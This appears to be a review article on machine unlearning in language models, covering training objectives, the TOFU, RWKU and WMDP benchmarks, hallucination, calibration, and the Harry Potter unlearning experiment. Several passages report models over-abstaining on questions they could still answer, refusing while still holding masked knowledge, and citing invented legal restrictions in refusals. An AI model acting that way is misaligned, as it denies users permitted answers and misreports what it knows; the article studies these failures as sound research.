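# Calibration, abstention and hallucination in language models after unlearning

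## What unlearning does to a model's confidence and truthfulness

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen parts of what it learned. With large language models, the reasons are mostly legal or protective. A private person invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law, a publisher objects to memorised text, or a developer wants the model to stop giving out knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the material would remove that knowledge, but it is too expensive for a large model, and the developer would first have to find every passage that taught the model the fact in question. Researchers therefore train the finished model a little further, on a small set of examples, until it no longer gives the old answers.

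Unlearning changes more than the knowledge it targets. A model that has lost an author's name still replies when asked for it, and the training method largely determines whether it admits ignorance, invents a name or produces nonsense. Unlearning can also make the model refuse questions or invent answers on subjects it was not meant to affect, and it changes the probabilities the model assigns to both right and wrong answers.

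### The objective that most methods share

Training a finished model further on chosen examples goes by the name of fine-tuning. For unlearning, the developer assembles a forget set, the examples that the model is to lose, and a retain set, the examples that it should keep. Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of two terms, which *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives as the common formulation:

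$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt, y_f for the reply the developer wants after unlearning, and D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets. The loss ℓ(y | x; θ) is small when the model gives reply y a high probability after prompt x. The right-hand term is ordinary training on the retain set, and λ sets how much it counts. If there is no retain set, λ is zero.

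Some methods do not specify a wanted reply y_f, so they use a different loss in the forget term. The simplest choice is the ordinary loss on the old answer with its sign reversed, so that minimising the sum lowers the old answer's probability. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with λ equal to 1 and found that it did better than the reversed loss alone, without the retain term. It also tested another common retain term, which penalises the model when its next-word predictions move away from the original model's.

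Neither the forget term nor the retain term in the unlearning objective measures truth or confidence. The forget term rewards one reply or penalises another on the prompts in the forget set, and the retain term preserves the model's behaviour on the examples in the retain set. The model's response to a paraphrased question, or to a question about a similar person who isn't in the retain set, depends on how the training generalises.

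*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines the ideal that the sum is meant to approximate as the retrained model, which results from running the same learning algorithm on the retain set alone. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on the forget set.

Unlearning methods fall into three families, depending on what the forget term does. Suppression lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying a new one. Replacement training teaches the model an invented alternative as if it were fact. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar.

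Papers classify unlearning methods differently. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calls unlearning targeted if the developer specifies the new reply and untargeted otherwise. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts methods that scramble the model's internal representation of the forget set in a separate group. Those methods don't specify a new answer either, so they count as suppression in the sense above.

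### One question and four replies

One question in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. The correct answer is a man named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yuan and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a suppression method, with a retain term to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned these authors. When asked the question afterwards, the model replied that the author's name is Fatima Al-Sabah and that she was born in Kuwait City on that date. The reply repeats the details in the question and gives the surname of Kuwait's ruling family, so a reader without access to the benchmark would have no reason to doubt it.

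| Subject of the question | Reply | What kind of reply it is |
|---|---|---|
| Author born in Kuwait City (forget set) | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | The old answer: unlearning failed |
| Author born in Kuwait City (forget set) | "I don't know" | Abstention |
| Author born in Kuwait City (forget set) | Fatima Al-Sabah | Hallucination |
| Romance author from Kingston, Jamaica (retain set) | "That's a mystery to me as well" | Over-abstention: the model should still name Jordan Sinclair |

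A hallucination is a fluent, specific answer that is false or unsupported by the model's knowledge. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each reply with the reference answer. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it answered the question directly and contradicted the reference, but not if it apologized or admitted ignorance. This test catches the false answer "Fatima Al-Sabah" but would miss a lucky guess, which is just as unsupported but agrees with the reference.

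*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and replies that decline but still offer a guess in between. A model may decline because the question has no answer, because a reply could do harm or because it lacks the knowledge. For most forget sets, an honest refusal should be based on lack of knowledge.

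Over-abstention means declining questions that the model should and could still answer. The reply about Jordan Sinclair, the Kingston author, came from a model trained to refuse questions about 20 other authors, even though its training included a retain term meant to protect the remaining authors. Over-abstention also occurs without unlearning. The survey by Wen and colleagues covers studies in which fine-tuning on examples of refusal made models wrongly refuse more questions.

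*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces the term "hallucination spillover" for a rise in invented answers on subjects outside the forget set. After replacement training, the paper's models hallucinated substantially more often on HaluEval, a general hallucination test unrelated to the people they had been trained to forget.

### Calibration, and where the probability goes

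Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated on those answers if eighty are correct, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if fifty are. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary measure, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to its answer or the confidence it expresses in words, and the two may differ.

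A model can be poorly calibrated even before unlearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested models' probabilities on 100 positive and 100 negative items to see whether they could be used to judge which facts a model held. Qwen3.5-27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.144. Temperature scaling, which here divided the model's raw scores by 1.6 before converting them into probabilities, reduced the error to 0.062. A divisor above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the uncorrected model was overconfident. Gemma4-31B-Base started at 0.077 and hardly changed. The exact values are rough with only 200 items, but the difference between the two models is a reason to measure calibration before unlearning as well as after.

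Unlearning disturbs calibration because it moves probability between tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of a correct answer such as "Basil", other tokens gain it. Training that only suppresses the answer doesn't determine which ones. If most of the probability goes to "Fatima", the model becomes confident in a falsehood. If it goes to the opening of "I don't know", the model abstains. If it spreads thinly over the whole vocabulary, the output turns to gibberish.

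*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) conjectures that the probability removed from the old answer tends to move to replies that were already likely, which are mostly rewordings of that answer. The paper tests this by sampling many replies from the original model, sorting them into bands by probability and comparing their meaning with that of the old answer. After NPO, the model's replies were nearly as close in meaning to the old answer as the most probable paraphrases were, and clearly closer than the replies of a retrained model. A test that looks for the exact old wording would therefore show forgetting where little had occurred.

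### What a low score on forgotten questions can hide

Many unlearning papers score replies by ROUGE, which measures how many words of the reference answer appear, in order, in the model's reply. A low score on the forget set, which is meant to indicate successful unlearning, doesn't show whether the model declined to answer or invented something, or whether the old answer can still be recovered from its weights.

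Yuan and colleagues tested refusal training and suppression with NPO, each with a retain term, on the smallest TOFU task, which is to forget two authors. The refusal-trained model's ROUGE on the forget set was 0.0095, but it still gave each successive token of the true answer an average probability of 0.72. The NPO model's ROUGE was 0.44 and its average probability was 0.10. Which model appears to have forgotten more therefore depends on whether forgetting is measured by word overlap or by probability.

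Both figures somewhat overstate what the model knows about the authors. TOFU answers repeat much of the question, so a model can match many of the words without knowing the author. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE score of 0.36 for Llama 2 7B before it was trained on the invented authors, which makes 0.44 look much less like memory. The probability of 0.72 is also inflated, because the model is given the earlier words of the true answer before it predicts each next one, and many of those next words are in the question too. Still, the gap between 0.72 and 0.10 is too wide for this help to explain, since both models were scored on the same answers.

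Multiple-choice tests show more clearly than open questions what a model still knows when it refuses to answer. Gu and colleagues asked refusal-trained models about hazardous biology in both formats. The models often declined the open questions, but when they had to pick one of four options, they chose the right one far more often than a model that had forgotten the material would. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. Maini and colleagues had already described a related case, the "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's most likely reply is wrong but the old answer is as probable as it was before unlearning.

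A low score can just as easily conceal fabrication. A model that has truly lost the material will get about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, whether or not it would admit its ignorance in conversation. Gu and colleagues asked one unlearned model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew over heart risks, and it made up a description of the drug.

A single reply can also mix leaked and made-up information. One TOFU question asks for memorable books by Takashi Nakamura, another invented author. After Yuan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn a forget set of 20 authors, the model answered with four titles. It leaked two titles that are in the benchmark, "The Breath Between Waves" and "The Echo of Unspoken Love", and made up the other two.

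### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from three sets of questions, and each leaves something out.

**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' occupations. They then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs and tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Later papers call these tasks forget01, forget05 and forget10, after the percentage of authors removed. The remaining authors form the retain set. They also serve as the neighbour set because they closely resemble the forgotten authors, so damage is most likely to appear there. Questions about real authors and general world facts test for damage to less closely related knowledge.

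TOFU uses fictional authors so that retraining a model without the forgotten data takes little compute. No web page mentions Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so everything the model knows about him came from 20 known question-answer pairs. To get a model that was never trained on him, researchers go back to the base model and repeat only the short fine-tuning, without his pairs. For a real person, they would have to find every mention in trillions of tokens of web text and train from the beginning. The retrained model is a reference for how a model behaves when it has never learned something, although it too tends to invent answers about the missing authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto test bed for language models. The use of fictional authors is also a weakness, because the model learned about them only days before, from a few passes over tidy question-answer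 pairs, and models don't acquire real knowledge that way.

**RWKU**, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), tests the unlearning of knowledge that models already have. It targets 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, chosen by Wikipedia page views. The 13,131 test items on what the model should forget include 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions, and 6,984 prompts that use tricks such as role play to elicit the knowledge. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly before unlearning. Another 11,379 items cover neighbours, mostly people and things that the famous person's Wikipedia page links to. The benchmark supplies no forget or retain texts; Jin and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own texts about the person and unlearning those. It has no model retrained without data about the person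 for comparison, because nobody can remove all of that data from a web-scale corpus.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (**WMDP**) tests whether a model has unlearned a whole field of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, related topics and components of it, so that the benchmark doesn't publish anything dangerous. Researchers still use WMDP much as Li and colleagues designed it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, the forget set is WMDP's domain papers and documents, and the retain set is Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Unlearning succeeds if the model has low accuracy on the WMDP questions and unchanged accuracy on MMLU, a broad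 multiple-choice exam.

Every option in a WMDP question is a substantive answer, so a model can't abstain or make up an answer of its own. To test whether an unlearned model would abstain when it lacked the answer, Gu and colleagues had to add "I don't know" as a fifth option.

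## Deciding what the model should say about forgotten matters

Before choosing a training method, the developer has to decide what counts as a good reply to a forget-set question. Researchers have pursued three goals. The unlearned model can answer as a model retrained without the material would, give a reply such as "I don't know", or give a plausible, harmless answer in place of the true one.

Hsiao Yun-Hwa is an invented Taiwanese author in TOFU whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed. When Yuan and colleagues asked a retrained model about her parents, it replied that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. A model that admits ignorance would reply that it has no information about them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that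 gives substitute answers, and that system called the father a renowned artist. Imitation and substitution can therefore both produce a false answer, but the developer intends it only with substitution. With imitation it is a side effect of copying a model that guesses.

### Imitating a retrained model

Imitation is the standard formal definition of unlearning, and recent papers such as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) still use it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should mean this and nothing else. Training involves random choices, so retraining could produce many slightly different models, and their definition compares distributions of models:

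$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\; \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained model, and 𝓛 is the distribution over models that the random choices produce. Dist measures distance and may compare the models' weights or their replies to a set of prompts, and τ is the largest distance the developer will accept. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) recasts the definition as a game borrowed from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

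One advantage of aiming to match a model retrained without the forgotten documents is that it leaves little to the developer's judgment. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could mean forgetting his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, so someone has to decide what the request covers. No such decision is needed when the request is a list of training documents, because the retrained model determines what should remain.

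The definition also covers effects that testing the model on the forget set would not detect. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model may fail on those problems but still be good at hard mathematics because it trained on them. By the retraining standard, it is allowed to keep that skill only if a model trained without the examples would also have it.

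A retrained model doesn't behave the way most people would want. Yuan and colleagues tested TOFU's retrained model on the forget set, which asks about authors the model had never seen, and GPT-4o classed its replies to 74% of the questions as hallucinations. The replies had an average ROUGE overlap of 0.4082 with the true answers, but much of that overlap comes from words in the question, so the 74% is more informative.

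TOFU's reference model probably invents answers partly because of how it is trained. It never sees 20 of the 200 authors, but it trains on 3,600 questions about the other 180, each with a full answer. Nothing in that training teaches it to decline, so it answers questions about a missing author in the same confident format. A chat model that had learned to say "I don't know" before it lost the data might invent much less, so TOFU's figure shouldn't be generalized to all retrained models.

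Yuan and colleagues draw two objections from this. First, nobody can predict how an ideal retrained model would reply, because nobody can build one at web scale and its output is free text rather than a class label. The second objection is legal. If a person asks for removal and the model then makes direct but wrong statements about them, the person can't tell whether the unlearning caused those statements or the model would have made them anyway. Other people may believe and repeat them, and the person might have to publish the true facts to correct the record, which defeats the purpose of the request.

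A retrained model also gives some right answers. Kim and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model retrained without 20 TOFU authors on the 400 questions about them. GPT-4o judged, by majority of five votes, whether each reply leaked, meaning that it revealed specific information nobody could infer from the question alone. The retrained model leaked on 23.75% of the questions, compared with 98.25% for the original model, which had learned about the authors. The researchers also wrote indirect questions that leave out the author's name, such as one about the career of a Taiwanese leadership writer's father. On those, the retrained model leaked 3.60% of the time and the original model 15.60%.

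A model can get these answers right without having seen them because the missing facts resemble the ones it learned. All 200 biographies follow the same list of attributes, so a model trained on 180 of them also learns what such authors tend to be like. General knowledge helps too. When asked what inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku, the retrained model, which had not been trained on this author, cited the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The true answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. Kim and colleagues count this as a leak and attribute it to biases the model absorbed from the rest of the data. Some of the 23.75% must be stock phrases like these, which contain little information about the author.

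Retrained models score well above zero on other data too. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tests them on PISTOL, a synthetic benchmark of questions about relations between two entities. Their word overlap with the true answers on its forget set was 0.26 for Gemma 7B, 0.33 for Qwen2 7B and 0.34 for Llama 2 7B. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a lower score isn't always better. A model that refuses everything can score near zero on ROUGE and so appear to have forgotten more than a model that never saw the data.

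Whether the remaining right answers are a defect depends on why someone requested unlearning. If the aim is to remove the influence of certain documents, a fact the model can still guess without them isn't due to their influence, and defining unlearning as equivalence with the retrained model rightly allows it. But someone who wants a fact about themselves to stop appearing has no reason to care how the model arrived at it. Kim and colleagues adopt this second aim, rejecting equivalence as "not fully sufficient" and trying instead to minimise leakage in the replies.

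Imitation is also hard to verify outside synthetic benchmarks. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference model, so Yoon and colleagues say that RWKU measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge and WMDP measures how far it suppresses a capability.

### Admitting ignorance

In 2026, Gu and colleagues proposed a definition of honest unlearning that requires the model to admit ignorance. On retained knowledge, the model should remain as useful and honest as before. It should actually have lost the forgotten knowledge, say that it doesn't know, and maintain that answer when a user asks again.

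Gu and colleagues identify three kinds of dishonest reply to a forget-set question. The model may confidently reconstruct the forgotten knowledge, or it may fabricate an explanation or a substitute. It may also express uncertainty or decline, then abandon that stance when the user rewords the question or mildly presses the point. Gu and colleagues require consistency only on factual and high-risk questions, where different wordings should draw on the same knowledge, so variety in a poem or a story doesn't count against the model. They measure consistency with a second round of questions, meant to reflect an ordinary user's follow-up rather than a determined attack.

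The definition comes from earlier research on honesty in language models, which separates self-knowledge (recognising what one does and doesn't know) from self-expression (reporting it faithfully and consistently). Honesty after unlearning requires both. A model whose knowledge is only masked fails on honesty when it refuses, even though the user sees exactly the reply the developer wanted. Refusal is therefore a good outcome only if the knowledge has been removed.

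Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, reach a similar conclusion using probability. They measure a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers are about equally likely. They consider a fact unlearned if the model is as uncertain about it as a model trained on everything except that fact. They assume that a modern chat model that doesn't hallucinate will decline a question it can't answer, so they treat refusal as a sign that unlearning has worked.

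If a retrained model refused questions about the forgotten material, imitating it would be compatible with admitting ignorance. However, TOFU's retrained model does not refuse in most of its replies. The two goals therefore diverge when the reference is a retrained model that researchers can actually build, rather than an idealised one that refuses whenever it lacks the answer.

Two evaluations published in October 2026 treat refusal as the desired result. *REDaCT* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, counts coherent refusals as successes and made-up author details as failures. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, uses a judge model to score whether an answer admits ignorance separately from whether it leaks the truth. A wrong answer that doesn't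 leak the truth therefore scores high on forgetting and low on refusal. A comparison with TOFU's retrained model would penalize that answer much less, because the retrained model usually answers wrongly too.

Defenders of the formal definition reply that refusal is a legitimate aim but a different task from unlearning. Yoon and colleagues classify "I don't know" training as policy-oriented alignment, and they use separate names for lowering an answer's probability and for overwriting facts. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it matters in practice when a developer tells a regulator that a model has unlearned somebody's data, because a refusal doesn't show that the data no longer influences the model. A developer who wants the model to reply honestly can accept this point and claim only what the tests support.

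### What a refusal gives away

A stronger objection is that a distinctive refusal can reveal what was removed, as Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. In their example, a clinical assistant has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers ordinary questions about the patient but refuses oddly when asked about HIV treatment, the refusal discloses the link.

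The wording of a refusal affects how much it reveals. The refusal templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) include replies that decline "due to copyright/privacy policies" and one that claims a legal restriction. Users can tell from such replies that there is something to withhold. The replies are also inaccurate if the knowledge is gone, because the model then simply doesn't know, and if the model could still answer, the unlearning has failed. "I don't know" reveals less, provided the model also says it about other things it doesn't know. A model that guesses about every other obscure person but declines on one has marked that person out. The protection therefore depends on how the model handles gaps in its knowledge generally, as well as on the unlearning.

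Incoherent replies, like refusals, can reveal that a model has undergone unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) compared Yi-34B with a version that had undergone RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. The unlearned model's replies to hazardous questions from WMDP were often incoherent, while both models stayed coherent on general exam questions. An observer could use that difference to detect the unlearning. Suppression that breaks the model's fluency therefore achieves neither honesty nor secrecy.

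Perfect imitation would leave no trace of the removal, because by definition nobody could tell the result from a model that had never seen the data. This is the best argument for it in cases like the clinical one, where the existence of a removal request is as sensitive as its content. The need to hide the request also favors fluent substitutes, which at least don't make the removal obvious.

### Giving a harmless substitute

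Most substitution methods fine-tune the model on invented alternatives. The system by Kim and colleagues instead leaves the original weights alone and adds a small module that compares each draft reply with a stored list of forbidden facts and rewrites the reply if it finds a match. On TOFU, it reduced leakage on direct questions to 2.25%, compared with 23.75% for the retrained model. On indirect questions it leaked 4.80%, slightly more than the retrained model.

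Kim and colleagues argue that such rewrites are the practical goal for deployed systems because replies should stay natural as well as safe. They measure naturalness by the probability that the retrained model assigns to a reply's opening words. On direct questions, their corrected replies scored 0.1441, compared with 0.0130 for replies from a model trained to prefer refusals. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a retrained TOFU model rarely declines to answer and so gives refusals a low probability whether or not they are well written. The measure therefore inherently favours invented answers over honest refusals.

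Gu and colleagues reject substitute answers, mainly because a fabricated fact misleads users more than an open statement of uncertainty. A user who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but nothing prompts them to check a fluent false answer. They add that substitution usually relies on the narrow structure of facts about particular people or things and doesn't carry over naturally to a broad domain such as WMDP's. A method can swap one birthplace for another, but a whole area of virology has no obvious harmless counterpart.

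Sun and colleagues object that substitution adds knowledge instead of removing it, and call it obfuscation. Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau, in Schleswig-Holstein. After training on replacement material for people like him, a model placed the village of Rantzau in the state of New York, although its location was not something the model was meant to forget. Sun and colleagues suggest that the replacement texts had substituted the United States for Germany, and that the model learned the wrong connection. The original fact about Wattenbach's birthplace may also survive, since distracting alternatives only draw probability away from it, and a yes-or-no question that names Rantzau could still elicit it.

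Substitute answers can also contradict each other. The system by Kim and colleagues described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as an artist when the question named her and as a chef when it referred to her indirectly. Each reply is harmless alone, but a user who receives both learns that at least one is false. The problem is more serious for a real person, because the model would be spreading false biographical details about someone who had asked not to be discussed.

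On this evidence, admitting ignorance is the better default for facts about real people and for hazardous knowledge, because users may act on the answer. Substitution is easier to defend when nobody relies on the reply as fact, as when a model continues a passage of a novel in different words. The choice is harder when the removal must stay hidden, because a refusal risks exposing the request, a substitute deceives the user, and developers can rarely check imitation.

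### Checking first what the model knows

All three goals assume that the model learned the information to be forgotten. People who ask for deletion can list facts about themselves but can't see which of them the model learned, so the forget set may omit facts that the model learned and include facts that were never in its training data. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested both mismatches.

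The researchers took 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 question-answer pairs about each one into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups. In the first run, the forget request covered one learned group. In the second, it also covered the group the model had never seen. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent (training on the reversed loss) and recorded the average probability the model gave to the words of the true answers.

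| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Request covers learned facts only | Request adds never-seen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but missing from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding never-seen facts to the request hardly improved forgetting of the learned ones, whose probability went from 0.312 to 0.292. It mainly damaged the retain set, where the probability fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. The incomplete request did not make the model forget the facts that the request omitted about the same authors. Their probability fell to 0.624, about as far as that of facts about unrelated authors, so the decline was general damage and not forgetting that had spread from the requested facts.

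The researchers explain the damage through gradients, the directions in which training pushes the model's weights. For a small step of size η, the loss on the retain set rises by roughly η times the inner product of the forget gradient and the retain gradient, which is large when the two point the same way. With equal numbers of learned and never-seen facts in the request, the rise splits into two parts:

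$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{learned}},\, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{never-seen}},\, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle$$

The second part was much larger than the first throughout the run. The gradient for a learned fact mostly affects what is specific to that fact. The model has no specific memory of a never-seen fact, so the gradient for that fact affects what the model uses to answer such questions in general, which the retained answers also depend on. The experiment used plain gradient ascent with no retain term, the setting most prone to collateral damage, and a retain term might reduce the effect.

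*Confess What You Know* addresses this by questioning the model before building the forget set. It prompts the model for what it can say about a person and breaks the reply into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then prompts again for details that the first round missed. To filter out one-off inventions, it keeps only the facts that the model repeats consistently over several random samples, and turns those into the questions for the forget set. The procedure doesn't need the original training data.

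By design, the check keeps a false statement in the forget set if the model repeats it every time. It can't show which document, if any, taught the model a fact, so a forget set built this way is better suited to a person who wants the model to stop making certain statements than to a developer who has to show that specific data has been removed. The check also helps separate stable answers from guesses, which can look alike in a single response. If the model gives a different employer for the same person in every sample, it has no stable answer to forget, and the problem to fix is its guessing.

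## Training on replacement answers, and the inventions that follow

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used an early version of replacement training to make a chat model forget the Harry Potter novels. They believed it was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. Later methods replace whole answers or passages instead of single words, and tests of these methods have shown how training on falsehoods affects the rest of a model's knowledge.

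### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning of Llama 2 7B took about one GPU-hour, whereas Meta had used more than 184,000 to pretrain the model. They rejected the reversed loss for two reasons. First, most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, so if a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mainly teaches the model to forget how people introduce themselves. Second, penalising words that do belong to the plot doesn't work well. When the model completes a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, nearly all the probability is on "Ron" or "Hermione", and lowering the probability of "Ron" just raises that of "Hermione".

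They wanted to replace the label for each word of the books with the word that a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would predict at that point. They called this the generic prediction. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined them.

The first estimate uses a model that knows the books too well. Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 for three more passes over the novels (2.1 million tokens) and over synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them (1 million tokens). The result, the reinforced model, steers towards Harry Potter without any cue. Given "His best friends were", it continues with Ron and Hermione. Any word that scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original is probably there because of the books, and the method lowers its score:

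$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Each v is a list of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, with one for every possible next token. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that went up. The factor α, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5, controls how much it lowers them.

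This estimate fails where the original model is already nearly certain of a name, because more training hardly raises the score. It can also backfire by making another name more likely. If the reinforced model raises the score of "Hermione" but not "Ron", the formula lowers the score of "Hermione", and "Ron" gains the lost probability.

The second estimate therefore uses text with the names replaced. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the books and asked it to list distinctive expressions with a generic substitute for each. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch, "Tom" for Ron and "Jon" for Harry. They replaced the expressions in each passage, ran the original model on the rewritten text and recorded its predictions. In the combined method, these predictions replace v_original in the formula.

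Replacing names can make the training labels contradict the input. After "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is", the label would become "Jon", although the model still reads "Harry" at the start of the sentence. Training on such labels made the model's replies inconsistent. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left the second and later appearances of a replaced term in each passage out of the loss, and lowered the scores of replacements that had already appeared.

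### One sentence from start to finish

The sentence "Harry Potter studies ..." shows how the pieces fit together. The logits below are made up for illustration.

1. The dictionary turns the sentence into something like "Jon studies". The original model, no longer prompted by the famous name, gives "the" a logit of 5 and "magic" a logit of 4.
2. The reinforced model reads the sentence with Harry Potter's name in it. It gives "the" 5 again, but "magic" 7.
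3. The formula leaves "the" at 5, since its score did not rise. It lowers "magic" to 4 − 5 × (7 − 4) = −11.
4. "The" now has the highest logit and becomes the label. The original model then trains on the sentence "Harry Potter studies" with "the" as the next word.

Eldan and Russinovich reported the real next-word probabilities for this prompt as training went on:

| Next word | Before training | After 40 steps | After 80 steps | After 120 steps |
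|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| at | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| law | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

"Magic" disappears, as intended, but training also raises the probability of the model's top next word from 0.22 to 0.57. This is probably because the method keeps only the highest-scoring word as the label and discards the rest of the distribution, so the model never learns that several continuations were about equally good. That is harmless when the label is "the", but it matters more when the label begins a name or a profession.

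### What the model said about Harry Potter afterwards

The experiment worked by its own measures. Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the books on 300 prompts, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. None of seven common benchmarks of general ability dropped by more than 0.026. Both parts of the method contributed. When they used only the reinforced model, unlearning still failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. When they used only the dictionary, they could reach the same familiarity score only with a larger loss of general ability.

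The familiarity score counted replies that revealed details of the books or their typical themes. It did not count falsehoods, and the unlearned model produced many. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model said he is a British actor, writer and director. It also said that his two best friends are a talking cat and a dragon, and that Snape is a character from the television show "The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air".

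Some knowledge also survived. The model could still supply "Mudblood", the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. When asked for famous fictional schools, it leaked the name Hogwarts but invented a source, attributing a "Hogwarts School for Magic" to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist. Eldan and Russinovich described the leaks as few and no deeper than Wikipedia, and expected the method to suit non-fiction less well because it has fewer distinctive names to replace. A 2024 reply, *The Boy Who Survived*, is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". Inventions can be hard to spot by eye. According to the reply's acknowledgements, its author took the fantasy novelist Jasper Fforde for a hallucination until a colleague explained who he was.

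### Replacing whole answers

Later methods have a language model write a complete false text instead of choosing a stand-in for each word. The simplest is counterfactual tuning (CFT), which uses the ordinary training loss to fine-tune the model on passages about the person that contain invented facts. This loss does not penalise the old facts, so they lose probability only as far as the new ones displace them.

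Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds that penalty. Developers normally use it to make chat models more helpful by showing them pairs of replies, one better than the other. For unlearning, the better reply is the replacement y_alt and the worse one is the old answer y_f:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{alt}}\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{alt}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi(y_f\mid x)}\right)$$

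π is the original model, π_θ is the model in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first fraction grows as the replacement becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and the second shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely. Both changes reduce the loss. The constant β sets how quickly the training updates weaken as the model changes. Without the first fraction, the formula is NPO, the suppression method after which the model made up "Fatima Al-Sabah" for the author from Kuwait City.

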